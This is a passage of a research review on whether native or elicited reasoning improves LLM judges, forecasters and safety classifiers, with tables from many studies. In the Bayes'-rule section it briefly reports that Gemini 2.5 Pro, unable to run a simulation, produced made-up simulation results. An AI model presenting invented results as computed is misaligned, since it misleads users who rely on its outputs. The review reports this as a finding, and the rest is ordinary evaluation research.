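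The advantage of reasoning may be smaller for stronger judges. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning. When the two modes disagreed, choosing the better one for each item would have raised accuracy, but by less for the larger models, whose direct verdicts were already better. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested newer models, including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found an accuracy of 96.5% at default reasoning effort and 96.4% at low effort. On ambiguous items, the figures were 64.2% and 64.5%. More reasoning therefore had little benefit, but both settings included some, so the results don't show whether a judge with none would do as well.

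### Translations and summaries

In *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) found that most reasoning models agreed less with human ratings than similar models without native reasoning. They tested DeepSeek R1, which is DeepSeek V3 trained to reason, and smaller models derived from R1. They also compared OpenAI's o3-mini with GPT-4o-mini.

The first number in each cell of the table is for the reasoning model. The summary column gives the average Kendall correlation on SummEval, the dataset that Chiang and Lee used. The translation columns give Pearson correlations.

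| Reasoning model and counterpart | Summaries | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3 | 0.351, 0.399 | 0.364, 0.490 | 0.441, 0.512 |
| R1 Llama 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.315, 0.375 | 0.421, 0.590 | 0.451, 0.522 |
| R1 Qwen 32B, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.355, 0.393 | 0.388, 0.521 | 0.465, 0.519 |
| R1 Llama 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.174, 0.228 | 0.310, 0.476 | 0.410, 0.421 |
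| o3-mini at high effort, GPT-4o-mini | 0.337, 0.346 | 0.577, 0.410 | 0.568, 0.487 |

Each row compares two different models, so differences in their training other than reasoning could explain the gap. The match between o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini is also a guess, because OpenAI has not published the size of either.

The comparison within o3-mini avoids both problems. More reasoning helped this model judge translations from English to German, raising its correlation from 0.471 at low effort to 0.517 at medium and 0.577 at high. It made almost no difference on summaries, where the correlation stayed between 0.333 and 0.337.

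Judges with reasoning were not always better at rating consistency, which is how well a summary's facts match the article, although reasoning might be expected to help most there. DeepSeek R1 did much better than V3 (0.565 to 0.331), but o3-mini did much worse than GPT-4o-mini (about 0.24 to 0.43).

For translations, the prompt required every model to identify the errors before scoring. Even the models without native reasoning therefore produced a visible analysis, and the comparison measured what native reasoning added to it. Native reasoning sometimes made the judgements worse. In one example, R1 found two minor problems with wording and structure but overestimated their severity. This resembles the harsher scores that Chen and colleagues found when GPT-4 gave its reasons first.

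### Four ways to grade a text's difficulty

Thieffry and Martinc compared direct scores with three kinds of reasoning. The models graded texts from three English collections and from Slovenian schoolbooks, using scales with between 3 and 13 levels. In the *elicited* condition, models without native reasoning wrote an analysis before the score. In the *native* condition, models with native reasoning used it. The *two-call* condition put the analysis and the grading in separate calls.

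The table shows the average change from direct scoring by the same models.

| Condition | Rank correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Native reasoning | +0.136 | +0.186 |
| Elicited reasoning | +0.006 | −0.027 |
| Two calls | −0.004 | −0.045 |

Thieffry and Martinc conclude that reasoning helps only when the model produces it natively. However, Phi-4 and gemma-3-27b-it wrote the elicited analyses, while GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B reasoned natively, so the gap between the conditions could partly reflect how much room each model had to improve.

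Without graded examples in the prompt, GLM's average rank correlation over the four collections was 0.585 with direct scores, 0.680 with two calls and 0.731 with native reasoning. Two calls therefore gave about two thirds of the gain from native reasoning, so a separate written analysis can help some models considerably.

Graded examples provided some of the same benefit as reasoning. Adding one example per level raised the rank correlation by 0.080 for direct scoring but by only 0.016 for native reasoning. The advantage of native reasoning fell from 0.176 with no examples to 0.116 with three per level. Reasoning therefore helps less when the user has a few graded texts to supply.

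The differences also have to be larger than the variation between runs. In the repeated runs described above, the rank correlation moved by 0.049 without examples and by 0.122 with one example per level. The average changes for elicited reasoning and two calls are far smaller than this variation. The gain from native reasoning is larger and appeared in all four collections.

### Why the studies disagree

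Jayarao and colleagues' results conflict less with those of Wang and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both studies found that small judges do better with reasoning when picking one of two answers. In RewardBench's maths and code category, for example, a short explanation raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 64.6% to 78.3%. Reasoning hurt small judges mainly when they scored answers, which Jayarao and colleagues did not test.

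The readout explains another part of the disagreement. Thieffry and Martinc used the most likely grade and found that eliciting reasoning had almost no effect on average. With the same readout, Wang and colleagues found a difference of only 1.4 points between single-answer scores with and without an explanation. They found the large advantage for direct scores when they used the mean, which draws on the spread that an explanation tends to remove.

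How researchers remove reasoning also affects the results. Switching it off within one model keeps everything else the same, and comparisons of this kind (Qwen3 judges, readability grades and o3-mini's effort settings) mostly find that reasoning helps or makes no difference. The clearest losses from native reasoning come from Larionov and colleagues' comparisons of separately trained models. But switching reasoning off can understate how well direct scoring works if the developer trained that mode less thoroughly, and a model built to answer directly might do better.

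The task explains some of the remaining differences. Native reasoning helped Qwen3 most with maths, code and hard comparisons, and hardly at all with ordinary chat, where the 4B judge was already right 95% of the time. The readability results are harder to explain this way, because grading a text involves no obvious calculation. But the prompts defined every level, so reasoning may have helped the models apply the definitions.

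None of these studies compared native reasoning with the mean of a direct score distribution in the same model. That comparison would test the strongest form of reasoning against the best readout for direct scores. Researchers could run it on open-weight models that let them switch reasoning off and read the token probabilities.

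## Tasks where the correct weight of evidence is known

In some artificial tasks, the rules fix the weight of every piece of evidence, so an experimenter can compute the right answer and find out which pieces a model overweighted or ignored. In essay grading, nobody can calculate how much an essay's structure should count towards its grade. The artificial tasks test evidence integration more directly than grading does, because they can reveal when a model reaches the right answer with the wrong weights.

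### Counting letters one at a time

The simplest rule is to weight every item equally. Xue and colleagues showed models one capital letter per turn and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The baseline condition had 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. The prompt included the approximate split, 55% to 45%, but not which letter was ahead. Other conditions used 20 or 60 letters, narrower or wider margins, or extra letters that the model had to ignore.

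The researchers inserted the reply "WAIT" after every letter except the last, so the model always saw the full sequence before the conversation split into direct and reasoning branches. Both branches contained the same messages, and the reasoning branch allowed up to 4,096 tokens of native reasoning. Seven models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, each received 200 sequences per condition.

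A running difference solves the task. It starts at 0, rises by 1 for each A, falls by 1 for each B and stays the same for everything else. If it ends above 0, the answer is A. Each target letter changes the total by one, wherever it appears in the sequence.

### Estimating the weight of each letter

To see how much each letter mattered to a model, Xue and colleagues fitted a regression:

y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, summed over every position i

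Here xᵢ is +1 if the letter at position i is A, −1 if it is B and 0 if it is neither. The model's final preference, y, is the log odds it gives A over B, and b is any overall bias towards one of them. The *integration weight* wᵢ is how far a target letter at position i moves y when the other letters stay the same. Estimating 40 weights from 200 sequences is noisy, so the fit includes a small penalty on large weights.

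A model that counts perfectly gives equal weight to the evidence at every position. The size of that weight affects only how certain the model is, so a model integrates evidence well if its weights are equal across positions.

Suppose the letters are A, A, A, A, B, B, so A wins four to two. The table compares a judge that weights all letters equally with an invented one that favours recent letters. Each entry is the letter's contribution to y, and b is 0.

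| Position and letter | 1: A | 2: A | 3: A | 4: A | 5: B | 6: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +2.0 |
| Recency weights | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 | −1.5 | −2.7 | −2.4 |

The first judge picks A with 88% probability. The second wrongly picks B with 92% probability, because it gives the last two letters more weight than the first four.

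If the same letters arrive in reverse order, the second judge's total becomes +4.2, and it picks A with near certainty. A tally of right and wrong answers would count that answer as correct, even though the judge's weights are just as bad. The regression avoids this problem by using many sequences in which the letters appear in different positions.

### Direct and reasoned answers

Xue and colleagues scored each answer by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct letter. Lower scores are better, and a 50% guess scores about 0.69. Averaged over the seven models, direct answers scored close to this, but slightly worse than guessing in all but the two conditions with the widest relative margins.

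The direct answers may still have been right more than half the time and contained some information about the count. The measure penalises confident mistakes heavily, so overconfidence could have made them score worse than guessing. For example, a model that is always 90% certain but right 60% of the time scores 0.98, well above the guessing level.

The direct answers weighted the letters incorrectly. Their integration weights were slightly raised for the first letter, close to zero for most of the middle letters, and very high for the last few. Scores also worsened as sequences grew longer, although the longer sequences had larger absolute margins (6 letters out of 60, compared with 2 out of 20). Adding irrelevant letters did not make the scores worse.

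When the models reasoned first, scores improved at every length and margin, and the weights became nearly equal. Both branches started from the same history, so the difference arose between the last letter and the answer. The weights also became larger overall, but partly because reasoned answers are more certain (the sharpening described earlier). The fact that the weights became nearly equal is better evidence that the models were using the letters properly.

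### What the reasoning adds

Xue and colleagues considered two explanations. The model might build a count only when it reasons, or it might already have one after reading the last letter and need reasoning to use it.

In the four models whose attention could be recorded, the final answer attended mostly to the first and last of the original letters, with or without reasoning. Reasoning therefore did not help by spreading the answer's attention evenly over those letters. While reasoning, the models typically went back through the letters in order, wrote down intermediate counts and sometimes checked them. The final answer then attended to those counts, which could explain how the weights became equal while the answer's attention to the letters stayed uneven.

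The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers chose the detailed examples by hand, although most others they inspected looked similar, and a model's attention to a piece of text does not prove that the text affected its answer. They also did not check whether the models' internal activations held a running count before any reasoning began. To test this further, they propose comparing the effect of supplying correct counts with that of supplying uninformative text of the same length, and, in a second experiment, altering the written counts to see whether the answer changes accordingly.

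Recounting uses many reasoning tokens, and the model has to do it again for every new sequence. The number of tokens rose sharply with the number of letters but fell only slightly when the margin was wider.

In a second experiment, practice did not remove the models' need to reason before answering. They played ten games of 20 letters in one conversation, always answering directly, and were told after each game only whether they had been right. Over the ten games, they gave less probability to the correct answer, became more certain and put even more weight on the final letter. The conversation also grew longer with each game, so the extra text could have caused the decline. The feedback also gave the models little information about which letters they had given too little weight.

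The study has other limits. The models were small, using at most 12 billion parameters for each token. The letters came in separate turns, so a list in a single prompt might produce different weights. The difference in sampling settings between the Qwen models' two modes probably had little effect on the direct scores, because the researchers read them from the model's probabilities before it had generated any text in that branch, but other settings might have produced better or worse reasoning.

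### How much old evidence counts against new

The same weakness appears in larger models. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight a model gives its existing estimate when new evidence arrives, expressed as a number of observations. They gave models 64 coin tosses, either as a list of outcomes or as totals, and then added 16 more.

If every bias of the coin is considered equally likely at the start, the probability that the next toss is heads, after k heads in n tosses, is (k + 1) / (n + 2). After 32 heads in 64 tosses, that is 50%. If 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the estimate should rise to 45/82, or 55%. A model that treats the first 64 tosses as though there had been only 20, half of them heads, would move to 23/38, or 61%. The size of the move therefore shows how much weight the model gives the earlier tosses.

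When nine open-weight models answered directly, they gave the 64 tosses the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses when shown a list, and between 9 and 151 when shown a summary, depending on the model and on whether the question asked about the next toss or the next hundred. Models with up to 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion.

Li and colleagues also let three of the models, with 27 to 122 billion parameters, reason before answering. These models then weighted the 64 tosses as if there were between 58 and 67 of them, in either form. In their reasoning, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. When they miscounted, their answer matched the wrong total. This supports the view that the written count determines the answer, since an answer computed separately from the tosses would probably not repeat the mistake.

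The results also suggest that a direct answer can reflect some information about the total. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B's estimates followed the share of heads in a list of 64 tosses almost perfectly, although it could rarely count the heads correctly. A model can apparently roughly estimate the proportion without tracking how many tosses support it. This makes no difference to a single forecast, but it causes the model to revise the forecast incorrectly when more evidence arrives.

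Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the list and the summary a weight near 64. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the list. These results are weak evidence about direct answers, because Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning cannot be switched off and the other two models' replies do not show what computation came before them.

### Updating over many turns

In the letter task, a model could fail just by losing count. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, removed that difficulty from one of their tests. They showed seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, up to 100 coin tosses, one per turn, and stated the running totals in the prompt before each prediction. They compared each model's probability of heads with the same formula, (k + 1) / (n + 2), and reported the average absolute difference.

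Even with the correct count, the models made large errors. Smaller models' estimates were often too close to 50%, while larger models' estimates were often too close to 0% or 100%.

Part of the larger models' error may come from the question, which required a one-letter prediction of the next flip. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the best single prediction is always heads. A model that put nearly all its probability on heads could have been giving the best prediction instead of estimating the coin's bias.

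In a second test, the models saw 50 ratings by one person and had to work out which of four viewer types the person belonged to, then predict the person's rating of another film. Labels replaced the titles and genres so that the models could not rely on knowledge of the films. Error was measured as the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, on a scale of 0 to 100 where 0 is a perfect match.

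| Model | Error on viewer type | Error on rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger model in each family was better at identifying the viewer type but much worse at predicting the probability of each rating. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the prompt gave only each type's average rating for a film, while the correct answer used the full spread of ratings. A larger model may have put most of its probability on one rating when several were plausible. Even so, the table shows that identifying the viewer type more accurately did not guarantee a better forecast.

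In these BayesBench tests, the models had to respond with a single letter, and the researchers recorded its probability, so the tests do not compare reasoned with direct answers. The closest they came was a version of the rating question that began by stating which type the model itself had judged most likely. Including this conclusion improved some models' predictions, but the gains were modest and uneven.

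### Applying Bayes' rule

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared direct and reasoned answers on a task that requires giving pieces of evidence unequal weights. The prompt gave the starting probability of each of several fictional proteins, the distribution of its properties and the results of experiments. The model then had to state each protein's updated probability, for which Bayes' rule gives the correct answer.

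One small example had four equally likely proteins and one measurement, −1.47. The measured property averages −0.78 for Xylocorein, which makes the result fairly ordinary, and 0.94 for Nebulase, which would make it rare. The normal densities are about 0.354 and 0.012, a likelihood ratio of 29 to 1. The measurement practically rules out the other two proteins. The table shows Gemma-4-31B's answers.

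| Protein | Direct answer | After reasoning | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 64.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Nebulase | 35.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| The other two | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The direct answer ranks the proteins correctly but gives the evidence too little weight, treating evidence of 29 to 1 as if it were less than 2 to 1. Checking only whether the model named the most likely protein would have missed this error.

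The error measure was the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For correct probabilities p and model probabilities q, it is

Σ p · ln(p / q), summed over every protein.

It is 0 for a perfect match and becomes very large if the model nearly rules out a protein that is still plausible. In the example, the direct answer scores about 0.32 and the reasoned answer scores 0.

The full test had eight proteins and up to six experiments, with 40 runs per model. When answering directly, all five models departed substantially from Bayes' rule. By the end, they put at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true protein than an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. When three of the models used native reasoning, their divergence fell almost to zero, whatever the number of experiments. The models wrote out their probabilities in both modes, so a change in how the probabilities were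 measured cannot explain the gain. The remaining errors came from arithmetic slips and from reasoning that ran out of space. As in the letter task, accuracy took many tokens, since the models often used thousands to recheck an answer that was already right.

Reasoning was not enough in a harder version of the task, where the properties depended on one another in complicated ways and the calculation had no exact formula. The practical solution was to simulate many random cases. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to one such problem.

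| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

With reasoning only, the model correctly identified the need for a simulation, but it could not run one and produced made-up results. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and gave zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being right. Later evidence can't correct this mistake through Bayes' rule, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. When the model could run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation and came within two percentage points of every correct probability.

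Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind current models, and not every model tested invented a simulation. Gemma-4-31B recognised that it could not run code. But the Gemini example shows that a rationale can set up a problem correctly and still lead to a badly wrong score.

### From counting to weighing

Counting letters is an unusually easy test, because a model that remembers every item and gives them equal weight will get it right. Equal weighting would fail on the two witness reports described earlier. One report favours the event and the other counts against it, so a judge that weighted them equally would stay at the prior of 20%, although the correct answer is 33%.

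Evidence should generally be weighted by its reliability. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) applies this principle to models that receive conflicting text and images, where the less reliable source should move the answer less. Favouring recent items can also be correct. Xue and colleagues note that older evidence deserves less weight when the situation is changing, as it may be when a judge estimates a student's current ability from a year of homework.

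A model may also be accurate overall and still weigh its sources badly. According to *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025), GPT-5 Mini performed well on perceptual estimates but still gave the image too much weight when it also had text. Better accuracy after reasoning would therefore not prove that the reasoning had corrected the weights.

Evidence can also overlap. Two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, raise a probability from 20% to 80%. If the second report merely repeats the first, the correct answer is 50%. A written tally would show two supporting reports in both cases, so a model has to work out where the reports came from before combining them.

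When evidence is vague, the hardest part is deciding how much weight to give each item. The protein prompts supplied every distribution, so reasoning was needed only for the calculation. In the medical part of BayesBench, where patients exaggerated or played down their symptoms, the models had no such figures. The strongest models gave the patient's true communication style a probability of about 80%, but they did not reliably correct for that style when judging how urgent the case was. The models answered without reasoning first, so reasoning might have helped.

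Filbry and colleagues' other test offers some evidence that it would. In games of 20 Questions, models had to judge how well each possible animal fitted the answers so far. There was no outside standard for these judgements, so the researchers combined each model's own probabilities for the individual answers and checked whether its overall judgement matched. All three models that could reason were more consistent when they did, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. However, the researchers used token probabilities without reasoning and written probabilities with it, which could account for part of the gain. Consistent judgements can also be inaccurate, because a model can correctly combine mistaken probabilities.

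This consistency did not always hold on real forecasting questions. In separate conversations, Gemma-4-31B with reasoning gave a 70% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas by a certain date, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%, although the second event cannot be more likely than the first. When the researchers asked related questions in the same conversation, the model contradicted itself in only one of 30 scenarios. Some contradictions between conversations may be random variation, since the researchers sampled the answers and counted a deviation of any size. The same model had calculated the protein probabilities exactly, so its reasoning could apply the weights in the prompt even though its own estimates of uncertain events varied between conversations.

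## Predictions and classifiers checked against known outcomes

Experimenters can check a model's prediction about whether a shopper will use a coupon against what the shopper did. They can then tell which output format gives better predictions, even though nobody knows how much weight each fact about the shopper deserved. They can check text classifiers in a similar way, using labels from people.

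### Predicting what shoppers will do

Kraisingkorn and colleagues compared output formats on four retail tasks. Two involved predicting whether a customer would redeem a grocery coupon, one with 2,000 cases from Southeast Asia and the other with 2,318 from a public US dataset. The third involved predicting whether an online shopper would redeem a voucher (3,120 cases), and the fourth, how customers would respond when a shop stopped selling a product (380 cases). The prompts contained the customer's purchase history and the details of the offer.

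The score was the probability of YES, which the researchers read either before the model had written anything or after it had written two to four sentences in the first person.

All the open-weight models were versions of Qwen3.5-27B. The untuned version had no retail training. The "multi-task" version was trained to answer about 92,000 varied retail and survey questions without a rationale, and the "persona" version was trained to answer as synthetic customers. The "rationale" version was trained on the multi-task questions plus 104,000 examples with a rationale before the decision. The "in-domain" version was trained to answer questions about earlier US coupon campaigns directly.

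The table shows AUC, the chance that a customer who acted gets a higher score than one who did not. One point is 0.01.

| Task | Model | Score-only | Reasoning-first | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery coupons, Southeast Asia | Untuned | 0.591 | 0.613 | −2.2 |
| | Multi-task | 0.697 | 0.682 | +1.5 |
| | Persona | 0.626 | 0.531 | +9.5 |
| | Rationale | 0.721 | 0.584 | +13.7 |
| Online vouchers | Untuned | 0.637 | 0.612 | +2.5 |
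| | Multi-task | 0.664 | 0.580 | +8.4 |
| | Persona | 0.664 | 0.519 | +14.5 |
| | Rationale | 0.683 | 0.558 | +12.5 |
| Grocery coupons, US | Untuned | 0.786 | 0.747 | +3.9 |
| | In-domain | 0.808 | 0.778 | +3.0 |
| | Rationale | 0.790 | 0.698 | +9.3 |

Kraisingkorn and colleagues report that answering directly ranked customers better in 12 of 13 comparisons. Besides the 11 comparisons in the table, they tested GPT-5.5 on the US coupons. GPT-5.5 does not provide token probabilities, so they had it write a number before or after its explanation. The AUC was 0.824 with the number first and 0.810 with the explanation first, a gap of 1.4 points (95% interval 0.6 to 2.2). This gap reflects only the order of the visible answer.

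The remaining comparison appears to be the one on discontinued products. After reasoning, the model predicted the same category for all 380 cases, so its predictions could not rank the cases. When the researchers read the probability directly from the same model, the AUC was 0.766.

Reasoning first improved the ranking only for the untuned model on the Southeast Asian coupons. The same model ranked customers worse after reasoning on the other two tasks in the table, so reasoning first can worsen rankings even when the model has no retail training.

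### The order test and the filler control

Kraisingkorn and colleagues ran a voucher test that changed only whether the model gave its decision before or after its reasoning. The AUC was 0.736 when the decision came first and 0.649 when the reasoning came first. On the full voucher test set, the best trained model fell from 0.841 to 0.775 when prose came before the decision. The two tests used different protocols, so scores can be compared only within each test.

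Kraisingkorn and colleagues also tested whether the tags that mark a model's thinking caused the drop in performance. Inserting an empty or neutral thinking block before the answer gave AUCs of 0.745 and 0.744, compared with 0.748 without one. Since the tags had almost no effect, they conclude that the content of the rationales caused the drop.

That conclusion is plausible, but an empty block doesn't test whether a rationale's length matters, and the neutral block tests this only if it is about as long as a real rationale. Giving the model another customer's rationale would have been a useful further check.

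Random variation between rationales explains only part of the loss. As described earlier, combining three samples recovered 28% of it.

### Rationales that neglect the best predictor

Each coupon task had one especially strong predictor. For the Southeast Asian coupons, it was how often the customer had redeemed coupons before, and for the US coupons, it was the campaign's track record. The rationale-trained model's scores followed these predictors less closely after a rationale than without one. The rank correlation fell from 0.716 to 0.305 on the Southeast Asian coupons and from 0.790 to 0.456 on the US coupons. Only 17% of the Southeast Asian rationales and 0.2% of the US ones mentioned the strongest predictor.

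By contrast, the in-domain model's most common opening phrases referred to the track record. Its correlation barely changed (0.739 to 0.720), and it lost only 3.0 points of AUC.

The rationale-trained model also wrote repetitive rationales. Its three most common openings accounted for 19% of the rationales in Southeast Asia and 33% in the US, and many rationales were about price sensitivity regardless of the customer. Customers with near-identical rationales get near-identical scores, which makes them harder to rank. The in-domain model's three most common openings accounted for only 10% of its rationales.

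Sharpening is a less convincing explanation. After a rationale, 87% of the rationale-trained model's probabilities for the Southeast Asian coupons were below 2% or above 98%. But 68% of the untuned model's probabilities for the US coupons were also extreme, and that model lost only 3.9 points.

These observations do not prove that neglecting the past rate caused the worse ranking. Anything that adds noise to a model's scores will both weaken their correlation with the best predictor and lower the AUC. An experiment could test the explanation by adding the customer's past redemption rate to each rationale. If the AUC recovered, and adding an irrelevant fact had no such effect, neglecting the past rate would be a likely cause.

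The past rate matters for good predictions. When Kraisingkorn and colleagues removed it from GPT-5.5's prompts for the Southeast Asian coupons, the AUC fell from 0.712 to 0.593.

### Better calibration from a worse ranking

The coupon example at the start showed that a rationale can improve calibration but harm ranking. On the Southeast Asian coupons, the multi-task model's Brier score (the average squared error, where lower is better) fell by more than half when the rationale came first, but its AUC, which measures ranking, also fell. A probability written before any verdict had the best Brier score.

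The Brier score can be split into two parts, which helps to explain the improvement. If a customer's error is the stated probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), then:

Brier score = (average probability − actual rate)² + variance of the errors

The actual redemption rate was 19.9%, and the average probabilities were 75.9% directly, 21.3% after a rationale and 22.2% for the written number. The split is therefore:

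| Readout | Brier score | Due to the wrong average | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only | 0.469 | 0.314 | 0.155 |
| After a rationale | 0.219 | 0.000 | 0.219 |
| Written number | 0.149 | 0.001 | 0.148 |

Subtracting 56 percentage points from every direct probability would lower the Brier score to about 0.155, well below the score after a rationale. Setting the resulting negative probabilities to zero would reduce the error further. The rationale's whole advantage in calibration thus came from correcting the average, and the rest of the error was larger with the rationale than without it.

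Written numbers are not always an improvement either. The in-domain model's direct probabilities were already good, with a Brier score of 0.104 on the US coupons, compared with 0.120 for a constant forecast of the 14% redemption rate. Having this model write a number instead lowered its AUC by 4.6 points and did not improve its calibration.

The trained models also failed when they had to give a kind of number that their training did not include. When asked what share of customers a shop would lose by dropping a product, they gave almost the same answer for every product. GPT-5.5 ranked these cases well, with a correlation of 0.894, but its estimates were consistently about 17 points too optimistic.

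### How far the retail result extends

Kraisingkorn and colleagues calculate that if neither format were better, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 1 would occur with a probability of about 0.003. This treats the 13 comparisons as independent, but nearly all the models come from the same base model, several share further training data, and the models in each group made predictions about the same customers. If the results are instead averaged within each of the four tasks, all four averages favour direct scores, and the probability that all four would favour the same format by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. The figure of 0.003 overstates the evidence, while 0.125 understates it because it ignores the size of the gaps.

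The three US comparisons of open-weight models are better evidence, because their intervals all exclude zero. Those intervals account for chance in the sample of customers, but not for possible differences between model families. The smallest gap for a trained model, 1.5 points, also needs caution, because a change in the software that ran the models moved some AUCs by 0.5 to 2.4 points, although it did not change which format performed better.

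Two results do not fit the paper's account, which links larger gaps to more training on the task and to a mismatch between the training and test formats. The persona model had the largest gap of all on vouchers, although its training concentrated on synthetic customers. The in-domain model's gap was slightly smaller than the untuned model's.

All the tasks are about retail customers, and much of the relevant evidence is numerical. On discontinued products, a conventional statistical model built from decision trees reached an AUC of 0.838, compared with 0.766 for the best language model. A language model that does well on such data may be acting much like a statistical model, in which case writing out its reasoning before giving a score would reduce its accuracy more than usual.

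*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports a different result from a test in which models predicted individual survey respondents' answers from social and economic data, with native reasoning on or off. Turning reasoning on raised the correlation between predicted and real answers by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4. It lowered the correlation by 0.015 for Ministral 3, a change small enough to be due to chance.

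Reasoning made each prediction take 21 times as long for Qwen 3 and 3 to 5 times as long for the other two models. This study and the retail one used different questions and different kinds of reasoning, so comparing them does not show which difference made reasoning useful here. Still, the result shows that a written chain of reasoning does not always make predictions about individuals worse.

### Classifiers that must rarely raise false alarms

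A safety filter that blocks many harmless messages will drive users away, so Chegini and colleagues compared reasoning with direct answers at very low false-alarm rates. They tested classifiers for detecting unsafe text in user requests or chatbot replies, and for detecting answers that a supplied source did not support.

In each cell of the table, the first number is with reasoning and the second is without it. The detection columns give the share of unsafe texts or unsupported answers that the classifier catches when it may flag at most 1% or 5% of the safe or supported ones.

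| Classifier and task | Accuracy | Detection at 1% | Detection at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, unsafe text | 80.6%, 76.9% | 13.8%, 40.0% | 46.0%, 62.6% |
| QwQ-32B, unsafe text | 80.6%, 80.4% | 8.1%, 31.7% | 40.2%, 59.1% |
| Lynx-8B, unsupported answers | 83.0%, 71.9% | 35.4%, 46.5% | 60.5%, 59.0% |
| QwQ-32B, unsupported answers | 85.8%, 81.4% | 39.2%, 51.8% | 69.1%, 65.6% |
| K2-Think, unsupported answers | 85.7%, 83.1% | 53.3%, 54.4% | 68.2%, 69.6% |

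Reasoning raised accuracy in every row, but by only 0.2 points for QwQ-32B on unsafe text. At a 1% limit, direct answers caught more in every row, though K2-Think's two results were almost equal. At a 5% limit, reasoning caught slightly more unsupported answers for Lynx-8B and QwQ-32B, but direct answers still caught much more unsafe text.

Reasoning did not improve accuracy for every model in the study. DeepSeek-R1 classified unsafe text correctly 80.2% of the time with reasoning and 81.9% without it, and Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning scored 77.7% with reasoning and 80.0% without it.

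### Fewer errors, held with more confidence

Reasoning can remove many false alarms but still make the strictest threshold harder to meet. In one comparison, a Llama model flagged 1,095 safe texts when it answered directly. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged 63 others, so the total fell to 453. But the remaining false alarms tend to have probabilities close to 100%. Chegini and colleagues tracked the probability through the rationales behind such errors and found that it rose steadily on average.

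An invented example shows how this can lower detection. Suppose there are 1,000 safe texts and 1,000 unsafe ones, and the limit is ten false alarms:

- Directly, the classifier gives 200 safe texts a probability above 50%, but only ten above 80%. A threshold of 80% meets the limit, and 400 unsafe texts exceed it, so detection is 40%.
- After reasoning, only 100 safe texts are above 50%, but 30 of those are above 99%. The threshold has to rise to 99.9% to leave ten, and only 140 unsafe texts exceed it, so detection is 14%.

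The reasoning classifier makes half as many false alarms at the usual threshold, but some of them outrank most of the truly unsafe texts.

Sharpening alone cannot produce this loss. If reasoning pushed the probabilities towards 0% or 100% without changing their order, the experimenter could move the threshold and catch the same texts. So some safe texts must have moved above unsafe ones, or so close to them that the scores no longer separate the two.

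With reasoning, the fine-tuned Llama classifier had higher accuracy but a lower AUC (0.855, against 0.884 without reasoning). This suggests that 50% was a poor threshold for the direct probabilities. On the OpenAI Moderation test set, direct answers ranked the texts better than answers given after reasoning (an AUC of 0.950 against 0.921), but their accuracy was only 66.6%, compared with 81.4%. A different threshold would probably have removed much of this difference in accuracy.

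With reasoning, Lynx-8B's AUC rose from 0.843 to 0.876. Its ranking therefore improved overall, and it worsened only among the highest scores.

Reasoning can also improve detection under the strictest limit on false alarms. On CovidQA, a set of medical questions, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it when at most 1% of good answers could be wrongly flagged. With reasoning, it wrongly flagged only 2.4% of good answers at the usual threshold, so the threshold did not have to rise far to meet the limit. The benefit of reasoning under a strict limit therefore seems to depend on whether it removes nearly all false alarms or leaves a group that the model flags with high confidence.

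### Combining both answers

Averaging the probabilities from the two modes often worked well. On CovidQA, the average caught 79.2% of unsupported answers at the 1% limit, more than either mode alone. This makes sense if the two modes make different mistakes, because a safe text then needs a high score from both to cause a false alarm. For Qwen2.5-32B on unsafe text, however, the average had the highest accuracy (82.2%) but caught less at the 1% limit than direct answers did (33.0% compared with 36.1%).

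Chegini and colleagues also told models to call a text unsafe only if they were at least 90% certain. When QwQ-32B reasoned before answering, this instruction raised its detection rate on one set of chatbot requests from 21.5% to 40.1% at the 1% limit, but direct answers still did better overall.

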